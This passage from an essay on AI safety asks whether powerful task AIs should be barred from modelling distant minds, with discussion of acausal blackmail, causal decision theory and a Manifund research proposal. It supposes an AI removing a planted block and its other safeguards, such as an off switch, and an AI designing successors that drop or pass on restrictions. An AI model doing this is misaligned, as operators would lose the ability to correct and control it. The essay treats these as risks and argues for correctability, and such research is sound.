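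To suspect an alien of planting the block, the AI has to imagine an alien planning to deceive it, which is the thought the block was supposed to prevent. So the argument works only against an imperfect block. But every block that anyone can build may be imperfect, and the AI could also start from a more ordinary suspicion, such as that a human intruder had tampered with it.

The same reasoning would apply to any safeguard. An impostor could have installed the AI's off switch, or its habit of asking permission, just as easily as the block. An AI that removes everything an impostor might have installed is already out of its operators' control, whether or not it was banned from thinking about aliens. If the AI's other safeguards hold, it should report the strange block to its operators and leave it alone. It might worry that those operators are the impostors, but a well-designed task AI would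 have to tolerate that doubt to accept correction at all.

It also matters that the AI in the story can redesign itself. A language model that is answering questions or writing software can't normally edit its own network, so it can't remove a block it notices. But an AI that helps to build its successor could leave the block out of the new system. The argument against banning the subject is therefore much stronger for AIs that do AI research than for ones that design drugs.

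Developers could also make a restriction less suspicious by being open about it. They could ask the AI not to reason in detail about distant minds, explain that doing so risks manipulation, and say that they expect to lift the rule later. This reveals that the subject exists, but filtering was unlikely to hide that from a capable AI for long. An AI that knows about the rule has no hidden restriction to discover, and it can say so if it thinks the rule is a mistake.

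### Making the AI indifferent to distant minds

Another approach is to let the AI think about anything but keep those thoughts from influencing its actions. Training it towards causal decision theory (CDT) would do this for thoughts about distant blackmailers and evidential cooperation, but not for thoughts about simulators. It also wouldn't prevent the AI from running a detailed model of a hostile or suffering alien.

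Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen think CDT is itself a danger. In a proposal on the funding site Manifund, they argue that others could exploit an AI that follows it, or one that is bad at decision theory. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published an example of such exploitation in 2021. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take only one. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

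A CDT buyer treats the contents as fixed. At most one box is empty, so the buyer must think at least one of them has a 50% or better chance of holding $3. That box seems worth at least $1.50, so the buyer pays $1 for it. But the box the buyer chooses is empty 75% of the time, so it holds 75 cents on average. The buyer loses an average of 25 cents per round, and keeps buying as long as the seller keeps offering. An AI company's rivals could make such predictions without a superintelligence if they could run a copy of the company's model.

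The team's other worry is that CDT tends to preserve itself. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself has no reason to prepare for predictions made in another universe. Its successors inherit that attitude, and becoming more intelligent doesn't necessarily change it. If the first very capable AIs follow CDT and design later ones, the later AIs may never cooperate with distant minds, even if they should. The team notes that other decision theories preserve themselves too, so it wants people and AIs to reflect carefully before any theory becomes permanent.

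AIs could come to favour CDT by accident. The proposal says that training AIs in games with several players usually produces CDT-like behaviour, and suggests testing whether the habit spreads to a model's general opinions. Kundu and colleagues later found that it did in Kimi K2.6. AI companies might also choose CDT deliberately, since copies that don't cooperate with each other are easier to control. The team accepts that this can be reasonable if limited to particular AIs. It also worries that early chatbots could spread their views on decision theory, because most people know little about the subject and can talk to a chatbot more easily than to an expert.

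Part of the case has weakened since the team wrote it. The proposal describes AIs as bad at decision theory, but the best ones now know almost perfectly what each theory recommends. Stronger models also tend to favour causal decision theory (CDT) less, which makes an accidental lock-in less likely, though a company could still reverse this trend through training.

The same team lists as possible future work a policy for how AIs should handle requests in this area, so that a well-meaning AI doesn't learn or reveal something harmful. The proposal doesn't set out the rules. A sensible policy might let an AI explain Newcomb's problem or summarise the published arguments, but not work out in detail what a particular kind of superintelligence would demand from it.

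Thomas Larsen, who helped to fund the project, thought it was very promising but worried that acausal interactions are so difficult to think about that the team might make no progress. He also called the work "sign uncertain", meaning that even real progress might do more harm than good. For example, an AI that gave up CDT for evidential decision theory (EDT) would become open to distant blackmail, unless it also adopted something like an updateless theory and applied it correctly. Partial success could therefore leave the AI worse off than failure. Larsen later gave the team the rest of the budget he had to distribute.

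### Jobs that a ban would rule out

Yudkowsky's rule rests on the premise, stated on Arbital, that no known job for a task AI requires such thoughts. A ban would do little harm even in explaining the Fermi paradox, which is an obvious candidate for such a job. Of the four explanations in the opening example, only the last depends on what old civilisations want. An AI could use astronomy and biology to assess how rare or distant such civilisations are, and tell the astronomer that it doesn't assess alien motives. Its answer would be incomplete, but completing it this decade isn't a matter of life and death.

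A possible alien signal would be harder to handle under a ban. An AI could still help check whether the signal had an ordinary source, since that mostly means ruling out pulsars, satellites and faulty equipment. But to read a message, it would have to work out what the sender meant and what they assumed about the reader. This work would be valuable but also the most dangerous, because a superintelligence could have written the message to manipulate whoever decoded it. If such a signal arrived, operators could lift the ban for one isolated system instead of preparing every AI for it.

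Long-term space policy also involves guesses about aliens. Governments might ask an AI whether to broadcast messages to other stars, or whether to launch probes that copy themselves and can't be recalled. A good answer would have to consider who else might live out there. But these decisions can wait, since each year of delay loses only a minute share of the reachable universe. A ban on such thoughts would do real damage here only if people went ahead with an irreversible project while their AI advisers were still unable to think about its effects on others.

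Decision theory is the clearest exception to Yudkowsky's premise, because researchers already want AIs to help with it. Oesterheld, Cooper and Nguyen say that many of their most promising plans depend on AI assistants, and they have been working on an AI critic that can find flaws in philosophical arguments. It won't be safe to let AIs think freely about imagined minds until somebody works out how an AI should respond to threats from such minds. If AIs may not help, that work will go more slowly and the ban will have to last longer.

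Developers also cannot cleanly separate this reasoning from everyday work. The Manifund proposal gives the example of a chatbot that should consider whether it would be bad for every copy of it to give the same advice. Recommending a quiet beach or a particular share might cause trouble just because millions of copies do so at once. Considering this has nothing to do with aliens, but it uses the same kind of reasoning that moved Gemini towards the host's answers when its instructions never mentioned a host.

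So Yudkowsky states the premise too strongly, although it is nearly right for most AIs. Almost everything people use AI for, including software, medicine and engineering, requires no detailed model of a distant mind. The exceptions are a few research jobs that a small number of closely watched systems could do.

### When a temporary restriction is justified

A restriction makes most sense for a task AI that is powerful enough to do serious damage, does work that doesn't involve distant minds, and still accepts correction from its operators. Such an AI loses almost nothing by being restricted, and if the restriction fails, its operators have a chance to step in. The AI should already have simple instructions to stop if that happens, tell the operators what it was thinking about, and do nothing on behalf of any mind it has only imagined.

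The restriction should cover detailed models and decisions based on them, but not knowledge that the subject exists. A total ban would require filtering that probably can't succeed, and would keep the AI from learning the published reasons for refusing blackmail. Developers have little reason to apply even the narrower restriction to weak systems, which can do less harm and are the safest to study.

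The case is much weaker for an AI that designs its successors. It could remove the restriction from them, or pass it on to systems that should not have it. Its makers would need to check each new system themselves and decide whether it should have the restriction.

A temporary ban also needs a way to end. Those who impose it could agree to review it once AIs can reliably tell threats from offers in cases nobody has written about, and can judge when their own reasoning has become unreliable. Until then, some people and a few isolated AIs would have to keep working on those problems. The review should come before anyone gives an AI the authority of a Sovereign or launches probes that nobody can call back.
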